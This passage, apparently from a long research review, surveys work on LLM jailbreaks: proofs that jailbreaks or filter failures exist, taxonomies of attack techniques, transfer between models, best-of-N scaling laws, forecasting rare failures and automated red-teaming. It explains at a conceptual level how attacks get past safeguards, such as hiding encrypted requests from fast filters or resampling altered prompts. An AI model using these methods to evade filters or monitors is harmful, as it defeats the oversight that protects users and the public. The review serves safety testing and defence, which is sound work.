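sentences can bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The proof works like Bayes's rule. A prompt that the ill-behaved source is much more likely to produce shifts the mixture toward that source, and the model continues accordingly. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence is 148 times (e⁵) more probable under the ill-behaved source. Three such sentences multiply the odds by about 3.3 million, which takes the ill-behaved source from a million to one against to about three to one in favour.

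Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of two to seven sentences. Safeguards make the required prompt longer but don't prevent the attack. If the developer puts fixed instructions before the user's text, the required length grows in proportion to their length. Choosing the best-behaved of n replies adds ln(n)/β sentences, or 1.4 for a thousand replies when β is 5. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more in total to offset the model's well-behaved replies.

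To test the theory, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and prompted the original model with sentences the copy had written. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the predicted length, and a standard aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

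The theorem requires more than a positive probability of bad behaviour. A model that gave harmful replies at random, one time in a million regardless of the prompt, would have a positive probability of harm that no prompt could raise. The mixture assumption also requires that harmful behaviour comes with a recognizable kind of text, and that including this text in the prompt makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. The second requirement is plausible for a model that simply continues text, but developers can train a chatbot to respond differently from the user.

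The theorem also doesn't give an attacker a way to find the prompt, because users have no access to the ill-behaved source. The experiment suggests that an approximate copy of that source can be enough, at least for attitudes such as disagreeableness. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory guard against such prompts, but a limit of a few sentences would make most chatbots useless.

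### A statistical argument

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) splits a prompt into a concept (what the user wants to know) and a query (the wording around it). The attacker can change only the query, so the request stays intact.

For a fixed harmful concept, they list the n possible replies and represent the model's behaviour as a point in the space of all probability distributions over that list. The harmful region consists of the distributions that give harmful replies a total probability of at least p. They assume that safety training leaves harmful replies possible, and that rewording the query can move the model's distribution a distance ε towards the harmful region. They then prove that the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

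1 − γₛ(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))).

Φ is the normal distribution function from the sphere theorems, and *a* increases with the number of harmful replies. γₛ is the highest density of trained models in the part of the safe region that the attacker can't leave, relative to a uniform distribution over the whole space.

The safe region is tiny by volume. Suppose that 100 of 1,001 possible replies are harmful and p is 1%. A distribution drawn uniformly at random gives the harmful replies about 10% of the probability on average, and fewer than one in 10^64 such distributions give them less than 1%. But safety training moves models into this region. If every trained model ends up in a part of it from which no rewording can reach the harmful region, γₛ is at least the inverse of that part's volume, and the guaranteed probability of a jailbreak falls to zero.

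The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is therefore too strong. Su and colleagues explain that the result requires training not to concentrate models in an extremely safe area, but the proof doesn't show whether real training meets this condition. The proof also assumes that rewording a prompt can move the model's output, without deriving the size of that movement from the number of words changed or attempts made.

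Standard safety training penalizes a model for drifting too far from an earlier version, which can preserve that version's harmful replies. Based on their analysis, Su and colleagues changed the penalty so that, for harmful prompts, the earlier version receives an added instruction to respond safely. The average attack success rate fell from 42% to 37% across direct requests and ten kinds of attack in HarmBench, a standard test of jailbreak resistance, and from 28% to 21% on a second test set.

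### Limits on filters

Many systems block harmful prompts or replies with a separate program, such as Meta's Llama Guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove limits on such filters. The proofs assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect its internals, that there are many different innocent prompts, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers in parallel.

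Under these assumptions, there is a model for which no such filter can distinguish some harmful prompts from innocent ones. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the key is the solution to a puzzle. The encrypted message looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the random choices that a text generator makes when it writes an innocent prompt. The model recovers the encrypted message from the prompt, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request, but the filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle.

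If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a similar result holds for every filter that runs in polynomial time. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

An output filter could still block the model's reply, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Their theorem about output filters therefore concerns replies whose harm is hidden in a puzzle. Such a reply might be a business plan with subtle harmful consequences, but not plainly written instructions for a weapon. For these replies, the theorem holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. A user could also ask the model to encode its reply, and a filter less capable than the model might not be able to decode it.

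The proofs use a model built specifically to decode hidden messages, and Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts. The results show that a fast external filter can't protect every possible model. They don't give a failure rate for any existing filter or cover monitors that read a model's internal activations.

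### Can training remove every escape direction?

Chen and colleagues prove that developers can't always eliminate refusal-escape directions without side effects. Their proof relies on a property of analytic functions, which are functions that a power series describes around every point. If two functions are analytic on a connected region and agree throughout a small region inside it, they agree on all of it. So the adjustment that exactly removes the directions around harmful prompts also determines the adjustment around harmless ones, even if that prevents good answers there.

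The word "exactly" matters here because an analytic function that can't be exactly zero throughout an interval can still be close enough to zero there for practical purposes, while taking very different values elsewhere. For example, 1/(1 + e^(−20x)) is about 0.000000002 at x = −1 and almost exactly 1 at x = 1. The theorem also requires the directions to disappear throughout a continuous region of embeddings, but the prompts that users can type are isolated points in that region. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that harmless prompts need a different adjustment in every model.

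### Deciding whether a jailbreak exists

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) defines the jailbreak oracle problem. Given a model, a prompt, a method of choosing tokens and a judge of harmfulness, the problem is to determine whether any harmful reply has a probability above a threshold. The threshold depends on the reply's length, because longer replies are less probable.

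If the model always picks the most probable token, there is only one reply to check. If it samples from the ten most probable tokens at each step, there are 10^20 possible replies of 20 tokens. The threshold τ reduces this number, since at most 1/τ replies of a given length can have a probability of at least τ. If every token in a typical reply has a probability of one half, and τ is the probability of a typical reply, there are at most about a million replies of 20 tokens to check, but up to about 10^60 of 200 tokens.

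Lin and colleagues use a program that first samples ordinary replies, then explores less probable ones in an order set by a harmfulness score. They found that most of the adversarial prompts they tested could produce a harmful reply with a probability that matters in practice, and that small changes to the sampling settings could greatly affect a model's safety. A harmful reply proves that the prompt can jailbreak the model. If the program finds none, replies it didn't search could still be harmful.

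Even a complete search would leave some risk. If harmful replies had a total probability of 10%, spread evenly over a million wordings, each wording would have a probability of one in ten million and could fall below the threshold. The search also covers only one prompt.

### Existence, cost and coverage

| Result | Existence of failures | Cost to an attacker | Coverage by a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
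| Concentration for strings | Close to most long strings, if tokens are independent and failures are not too rare | Polynomial, but possibly large | No limit |
| Wolf and colleagues | Some prompt works, if the model is a suitable mixture | Limits the prompt's length, not the effort to find it | No limit |
| Su and colleagues | Probable, unless training concentrates models in a safe region | No limit | No limit |
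| Ball and colleagues | Some models defeat every fast external filter | Low for the specially built models | No limit |
| Chen and colleagues | Some escape directions remain, if safety and usefulness need different adjustments | No limit | No limit |
| Lin and colleagues | Decided separately for each prompt | No limit | Checking every reply takes exponentially more work as replies get longer |

Only the jailbreak oracle problem directly concerns coverage, and it counts individual replies to one prompt, not probability or kinds of attack.

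An existence proof also doesn't establish how much effort an attack takes, and the company running a model can increase that effort without eliminating jailbreaks. It can add filters, monitor users over many attempts, ban accounts and train the model on newly discovered attacks. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and a monitor catches 5% of the unsuccessful ones and bans the account immediately. The monitor doesn't remove any jailbreaks, but the attacker now has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before losing the account, so a single success takes about 51 accounts on average instead of one.

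This defence depends on controlling access to the model. If anyone can download the weights, an attacker can run the model without filters or monitoring and make as many attempts as their computers allow.

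## How many different kinds of jailbreak are there?

Jailbreak prompts are too numerous to test one by one, but there may be few enough techniques behind them to test them all. If a few hundred techniques account for nearly all attacks, testers could cover every kind of attack. Published counts range from seven kinds to 5,688. Most of that range reflects how finely researchers divide attacks, but the largest count is also drawn from real users' attacks, which seem more varied than those in research papers.

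### Broad families

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) has the smallest count, with seven families of technique, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. It classifies 1,364 conversations from a university course in which 48 students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Most conversations combined several techniques. Success rates ranged from 9.4% to 17.2% across the families, compared with 6.4% for plain requests.

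Testing one attack from a family is not enough to cover the family. Attacks that gave the model conflicting goals succeeded in 11.9% of conversations, but those that used one technique from this family succeeded in 31.1%. A tester who tried only a weaker technique could mark the family as tested and miss much of the risk. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran twelve attacks chosen to represent the categories of a taxonomy, and they say that these do not cover every variant within a category.

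### Rebuilding new attacks from old skills

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, divided attacks much more finely. Their hypothesis is that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of skills from earlier ones. A skill is a single reusable move, such as presenting a request as academic work. They tested the hypothesis in three steps:

1. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from 32 papers on attacks, published between November 2022 and November 2024.
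2. The pipeline compressed the skills from attacks before 15 August 2024 into a dictionary of about 397 "primitives", and language models wrote the descriptions.
3. The researchers used these primitives to reconstruct skills from the later attacks, and scored how well the primitives explained them.

Dictionary learning represents each item as a weighted combination of a few entries from a shared list. Suppose that x is a list of numbers representing a skill, and d₁, …, d_K represent the primitives. The standard method looks for weights w₁, …, w_K that minimize

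‖x − (w₁d₁ + … + w_Kd_K)‖² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_K|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every nonzero weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer primitives in use. To learn the dictionary, the program also adjusts the primitives until the total is small across all the skills it compresses.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports that explaining a skill from a later attack took about five to seven primitives on average. The explanations improved as the dictionary of primitives drew on more attacks, then levelled off. Dabas and colleagues treat this pattern as their main evidence that new jailbreaks contain less and less that is new.

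### Are 397 primitives enough?

The levelling off is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score would also level off if new attacks contained something unprecedented that adding more old attacks to the dictionary wouldn't help to explain. The important measure is how much the primitives still fail to explain at that point, which depends on how strict the scoring is.

Using a language model to describe the attacks could also make them look more alike than they are, because the model may describe an unfamiliar trick in familiar terms. The later attacks cover only about three months, a short time for new ideas to appear. They also came from research papers, whose authors read one another's work and often use the same benchmarks.

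Even a complete list of primitives would leave a huge number of combinations. From 397 primitives, one can choose:

- 78,606 different pairs;
- about 8 × 10^10 sets of five;
- about 3 × 10^14 sets of seven.

At one test per second, testing every pair would take less than a day, and testing every set of five would take about 2,500 years. Many of these sets would make no sense as a prompt or would work in much the same way as others, so the number of combinations overstates the number of distinct attacks. But a single skill uses five to seven primitives on average, and an attack can use several skills. Red teams can therefore test every primitive, but they can cover the combinations only if resistance to small combinations carries over to larger ones.

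Some primitives are used much more often than others. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) labelled successful jailbreaks of three frontier models with the same 397 primitives. The ten most common made up 47% to 55% of all uses, and the most common ones differed between models.

### What real users try

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) studies jailbreaks by people who weren't instructed to attack anything. The researchers searched two public logs of chatbot conversations and kept 16,854 prompts that produced harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in these prompts. Merging tactics with similar definitions left 5,688 clusters.

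Three published attack methods yielded only 118 to 162 clusters each, but from about 400 prompts per method. A set of 666 jailbreak templates known as DAN ("Do Anything Now") is closer in size to the user logs and contained 510 clusters. The variety in the user logs therefore probably does not come only from their size.

The exact total means little, because it depends on how similar two definitions must be before the program merges them. GPT-4 was also told to look for new tactics, which may have encouraged it to find them. The overlap between the two logs is more informative. Analyzed separately, the logs contained 2,526 and 3,903 clusters. If combining them left the clusters otherwise unchanged, only 741 appeared in both, or 13% of the combined total. Either a third log would add many more tactics, or the program had split single tactics into several clusters because of differences in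 wording. Applying the 397-entry dictionary to these prompts would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Is there a ceiling on complexity?

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) argue that human ingenuity limits the jailbreaks people write. They collected 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets and analysed 103,981 of them. Their measures of complexity included length, variety of vocabulary, compressibility, readability, and how well a small language model could predict the text.

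Creo and colleagues compared groups using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random value from one group is higher than a random value from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the difference was below 0.15, which they count as negligible. The largest delta was 0.20, for length, meaning that the user's text was longer in a successful jailbreak than in a normal conversation in about 60% of random pairs, ignoring ties. None of the measures followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are relatively common. They conclude that the complexity of real jailbreaks has a practical ceiling.

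That conclusion doesn't follow. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic score rated both the user's and the assistant's text as toxic, whatever the user intended. An exchange of insults could therefore count as a jailbreak, while a polite request for dangerous instructions could count as normal. They chose this definition because intent is hard to measure in such data, but it means the comparison is mostly between toxic and non-toxic conversations.

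The statistics don't establish a maximum complexity for jailbreaks either. Similar typical values are weak evidence about the most elaborate jailbreaks, and the absence of a power law doesn't imply a maximum, since a normal distribution has none. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might develop more sophisticated attacks, which ordinary users could then repeat. Even if jailbreaks stayed simple, there could be many kinds, because complexity and variety are different properties.

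### Do the same jailbreaks work on different models?

A list of attack types is more useful if the same types work on many models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models. They sampled ten replies to each prompt from each model and defined the prompt's strength on that model as the average of a judge's scores for those replies.

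The similarity between two models was measured from their internal activations on 10,000 harmless prompts. The 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt were found separately in each model. The similarity is the number of neighbour links that appear in both models, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

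The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. To test whether similarity was the cause, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, which in one case raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it imitated. A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks based on personas transferred far more often than those based on ciphers.

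Models with the same training can still have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 75 base models of a billion parameters, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models for a dataset differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Each base model then went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, giving 150 models in all. For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, the researchers measured the share of a model's replies that were not refusals, and compared the results between models:

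| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Success on the first model's weakest tenth of prompts, relative to the first model | Same best attack template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 67% of pairs |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 93.1% | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | – |

Changing the pretraining run mattered much more than changing the data. Two repeat runs with the same seed did little to restore the agreement, with an average correlation of 0.844. Tiny differences in the hardware's calculations are apparently enough to give a model different weaknesses.

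The two studies are compatible. The prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run only about 7% less often, so jailbreaks did transfer. But when one template succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than another on one model, their order reversed on a model from another run 25% of the time, compared with 2% for models from the same run.

The experiment's main limitations are that its models are far smaller than those in commercial use and that its automatic judge missed many refusals. The judge put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which an audit corrected to 28%. Human labels for four of the models still showed closer agreement within a run than between runs, though the gap was somewhat smaller.

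A jailbreak found on one model is worth trying on others, especially similar ones. An attack's failure on one model is much weaker evidence that another model is safe. If a developer repeats the same safety training on the same base model, most earlier findings should still apply. After a new pretraining run, testers should repeat the search, even if the data haven't changed.

A model's overall failure rate is easier to predict from other models than its individual failures are. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared how 79 models replied to a small random sample of prompts, and combined this with existing test results for some of the models. Using 50 prompts instead of 2,622, they could identify the most susceptible quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94 (guessing would give about 0.25).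 But at that sample size, the prediction relied mostly on the assessed model's own results. Results from other models helped most with samples of five prompts or fewer.

### How far does a repair reach?

If attacks come in few kinds, developers might be able to block a whole kind after seeing one example. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six attack strategies. For each strategy, they took one successful example and had a language model generate 1,000 attempts to imitate it, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained an input filter on these attempts and harmless prompts.

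Averaged over three models, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and more than 15 for variants the filter had not seen. The filter blocked few additional harmless requests. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the original examples, but only about 1.3% of the time when it trained with the full set of imitations.

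The method works only after someone has noticed a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues point out that this may be too late if a single harmful reply can cause serious damage. They chose the variants in advance, for example by replacing one cipher with another, so the test didn't include attackers who adapted to the filter.

Later defences are meant to generalize to attacks the developer has no examples of. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes training on combinations of basic attack operations. This training also helped against four types of attack built from other operations, but the benefit varied with the attack methods that the training operations came from.

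Dabas and colleagues similarly trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on combinations of their primitives. The training improved resistance to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, while keeping refusals of harmless requests low. Covering more skills helped in a way that adding more data alone did not. These results are better evidence for the dictionary than the reconstruction scores, because primitives that merely reflected how a language model tends to describe attacks would be less likely to make another model safer. The results may also help explain why the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained on whole attacks did badly on unfamiliar methods.

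*Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 paper, describes a defence that needs no jailbreak examples. During training, it simulates the internal activations of a jailbroken model and learns to push them back towards refusal. Across three models and six well-known families of attack, attack success rates were mostly below 5%.

A fixed set of attacks can still make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), filters that had reduced a fixed attack's success to nearly zero failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker could learn from unsuccessful attempts. Users also change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website for sharing jailbreaks, to track how individual prompts gained and lost popularity during 2023. A test set that matched what users were trying in one month could therefore have much lower coverage by probability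 a few months later, even if its coverage by kind had not changed.

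## How much more do testers find with more attempts?

Testers who repeat an attack on the same list of harmful requests can keep finding successes for thousands of attempts, but later attempts add less. The attack succeeds early on easy requests, while the hardest may need thousands of attempts each. Researchers disagree about the exact curve that successes follow as attempts increase, and so about how well a small test can predict the results of a large attack. Their curves also assume that the attack never changes, but an attacker who learns from failures or switches methods can succeed even after a long campaign has failed.

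### Easy and hard requests

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000.

A list of requests behaves differently, because p varies from one request to another. Suppose p is 0.1 for half the requests and 0.001 for the rest, and call a request broken once any attempt at it has succeeded:

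| Attempts per request | Easy half broken | Hard half broken | All requests broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 82% |

Within 100 attempts, a tester breaks 55% of the requests, because few of the hard half break in that many tries. A tester who knew only the average p, about 5%, would expect to break 99%.

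If the attempts are independent and p stays fixed, one more attempt after N attempts breaks an additional share of the requests equal to the average of p(1 − p)^N. This share shrinks as N grows, so returns diminish.

Testers can easily make attempts that aren't independent. If neither the prompt nor the model's reply varies, 1,000 attempts find no more than one would. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the different replies to each request and dividing by N. The median ratio in its main experiments was between 0.97 and 1.

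### Where a power law comes from

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured these curves with an attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one gets a harmful reply. It used 159 requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o judged the replies, and people reviewed the ones it flagged.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply to 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. The attack got harmful replies to 41% of them within 100 attempts per request and to 78% within 10,000. The first 100 attempts succeeded on about 65 requests, and the next 9,900 succeeded on about 59 more. Many of these successes were partly luck, because resending a successful prompt produced another harmful reply only about 20% of the time.

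For many models, the attack success rate (ASR) approximately followed a power law,

−ln(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28. If the law continued to hold, the attack would break 93% of the requests within a million attempts. Hughes and colleagues tested the law over a shorter range by fitting it to 1,000 attempts and predicting the result at 10,000. For text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points, and the predictions were too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

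The power law is surprising, because the chance that a single request remains unbroken, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed in the same data that individual requests do behave this way. The power law appears only in the average, for the following reason:

1. After N attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N are broken, and nearly all with p well below 1/N are not.
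2. The share still unbroken is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N.
3. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b).

They prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law for large N only if the density has this form near zero. The exponent b therefore depends on how many very hard requests are on the list. A tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share to a tenth if b = 1, but only to half if b = 0.3.

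This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with its resistance falling faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had broken it on every request within the allotted attempts, so no extremely hard requests were left to slow the average down.

Papers sometimes use "coverage" to mean the share of requests on a list that testers have broken. A request counts as covered after one success, however many other prompts would also work.

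### Can 100 attempts predict 10,000?

A tester with 100 attempts per request could estimate each p from the share that succeeded and put it into the formula for a single request. But a request with no successes would then get p = 0 and count as unbreakable forever. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on every request, including the zeros. The prediction for N attempts from n is then

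ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) · (n/N)^α,

where α describes how the beta distribution behaves near zero, as b does in the power law. If 100 attempts break 60% of the requests and α is 0.4, 1,000 attempts should break about 84%.

The researchers tested three kinds of attack on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 159 requests and two automated judges. When they predicted the results of 1,000 attempts from those of 100, their method was off by an average of 1.7 percentage points and the simple method by 12. Their method's largest error was a 6-point underestimate. They also found that an attack that does better than another on the first attempt can fall behind it later. On GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations were less successful than a trained attack model at first but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

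Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent isn't constant. In this model, the logarithm of p follows a normal distribution across requests, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a power law does. Suppose −ln p has mean μ and standard deviation σ. By the rule that requests with p below 1/N are still unbroken, their share is roughly

1 − Φ((ln N − μ)/σ).

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli estimates μ = 4.40 and σ = 1.76. These values give an unbroken share of about 45% after 100 attempts, 8% after 1,000 and 0.3% after 10,000. The first tenfold increase in attempts divides the share by about 6 and the second by about 25, whereas a power law would divide it by the same factor each time. Biroli measured the exponent rising from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred.

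Biroli fitted this model to 100 altered versions of each request and predicted the results for 10,000. The predicted unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.2 for two Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution. However, the fit used 300 replies to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 replies per request, to predict an attack that draws 10,000. A tester who can collect only one reply per version would have much less data to fit.

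### Does the curve become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a different departure from the power law. Without an attack, repeated sampling broke requests at the slow power-law rate. When they added text optimized to cause a jailbreak, the unbroken share of weaker models eventually fell exponentially:

unbroken share ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

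Here ν is the power-law exponent, and μ (unrelated to Biroli's) reflects how difficult the hardest requests are. If μ = 0.01, even the hardest request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt. If μ = 0, some requests have chances arbitrarily close to zero, and the power law continues. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the exponential decline, while a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 still approximately followed the power law.

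Biroli attributes the crossover to short lists. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the others are broken, the curve follows that request's exponential. In the earlier example with two values of p, this happens within 100 attempts, when almost all the unbroken requests have p = 0.001. Biroli tested this explanation by drawing random subsets of different sizes from 400 requests. The curves for smaller subsets became exponential sooner.

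The two explanations are compatible. A strong attack raises p for the hardest request, so a tester needs fewer attempts to reach the exponential part of the curve. Biroli's attacks added random noise or randomly changed letters, so the experiments don't rule out Halder and colleagues' proposal that optimized text also leaves no requests with p near zero.

The results also depend on the judge. Biroli's main judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of replies as harmful, but a human check of one model's flagged replies found that only 14% were harmful. That implies false alarms on about 3.8% of all replies. If these were spread evenly across requests, 98% of requests would look broken within 100 attempts even if the model never gave a harmful reply, and the curve would be exponential. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, the predicted crossover for the same model moved from about 100 attempts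 to about 20,000. The drift in the exponent appeared under both judges.

| Study | Models | Requests | Judge | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama models | 159 from HarmBench | GPT-4o, with human review | Power law for many models |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 159 from HarmBench | Two automated classifiers | Power law |
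| Halder and colleagues | Llama and OLMo models, GPT-Turbo-4.5 | AdvBench and other sets | Mistral-7B | Power law, becoming exponential under strong attack |
| Biroli | Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters | Up to 400 from AdvBench | Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier | Exponent that grows with N |

The choice between these curves makes little practical difference for a tenfold extrapolation. For larger extrapolations, Biroli's evidence against a fixed exponent is the strongest, but it comes from small open models and mostly from one set of requests. Each curve also describes a specific attack on a specific list of requests, and a list with more hard requests would give a different exponent.

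### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A developer may also want to know whether any of the millions of different prompts that users will send could cause a rare failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even if that prompt never did so in the test. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

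In their model, a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by a constant factor below 1. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has −ln p = 10, a probability of about 0.005%, and the worst of 1,000 has −ln p = 8, or 0.03%. The factor is 0.8, so after two more tenfold increases, the worst of 100,000 prompts should have −ln p = 5.12, or 0.6%. A few hundred tries of that prompt would probably produce a harmful reply, although the original 100 prompts might have looked safe.

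Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and versions of both without safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

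Developers can use these forecasts as a warning that a failure is likely, but errors this large make them weak evidence of safety. The forecasts also depend on future users sending the same kind of prompts as the testers did. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword, which takes less compute than estimating the chance of any useful harmful reply, but the two probabilities may differ.

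### Attackers who learn

In all of these models, p is constant across attempts. A person or program that studies the target model's refusals can raise p during the search, and a more capable attacker may start with a higher p.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested how capability affects red teaming by having language models attack other models, much as human testers do. It covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs (more than 600 in a revised version). More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The paper suggests that human testers may therefore become ineffective against future models.

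A large gap in ability between the attacker and the target model could make extra attempts nearly useless. If the gap lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 10% to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 100 times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success. But human testers can use capable models to add to their own ability.

More computing power also has limits when the method stays the same. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran compared four kinds of attack by how much computation each used, and described their success with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. This type of curve always has a ceiling, so it can't show how much a better method would add. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which compares the computation spent on attacks and on defensive training, found that attackers were ahead at every model size studied.

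OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. It learned by competing against a group of defending models, which became harder to attack during training. OpenAI then compared it with human testers on prompt injection, in scenarios it had not trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many hours or attempts each side used, so GPT-Red's advantage could come partly from trying more often. A second test suggests that specialized training also matters. In ten scenarios where the attacker tries to make a coding agent leak data, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 instructed to act as an attacker, and used fewer tokens.

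OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. If every attempt had the same independent 0.05% chance of success, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The real chance would be lower if a few easy scenarios accounted for most of the failures. A different attacker might do better, because the model had trained against GPT-Red.

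### What large campaigns found

Human testers usually report their effort in hours instead of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of leading models since November 2023. It includes the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards. UKTN (2025) reported that this time rose from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, about a 40-fold increase, but that the testers still found a way past every system's safeguards.

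The longest campaign targeted Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system of filters against jailbreaks. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking it and found only one fully successful attack. In February 2026, the institute announced a fully automated method that also succeeded, without access to the system's internals. It believes this was the first automated attack to do so.

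After 3,700 hours with a single success, a tester could reasonably have concluded that more hours of the same work would find little, but not that a different method would also find little. The effort behind the campaign can't be compared with the effort behind the automated attack, because human hours and computing time are different resources.

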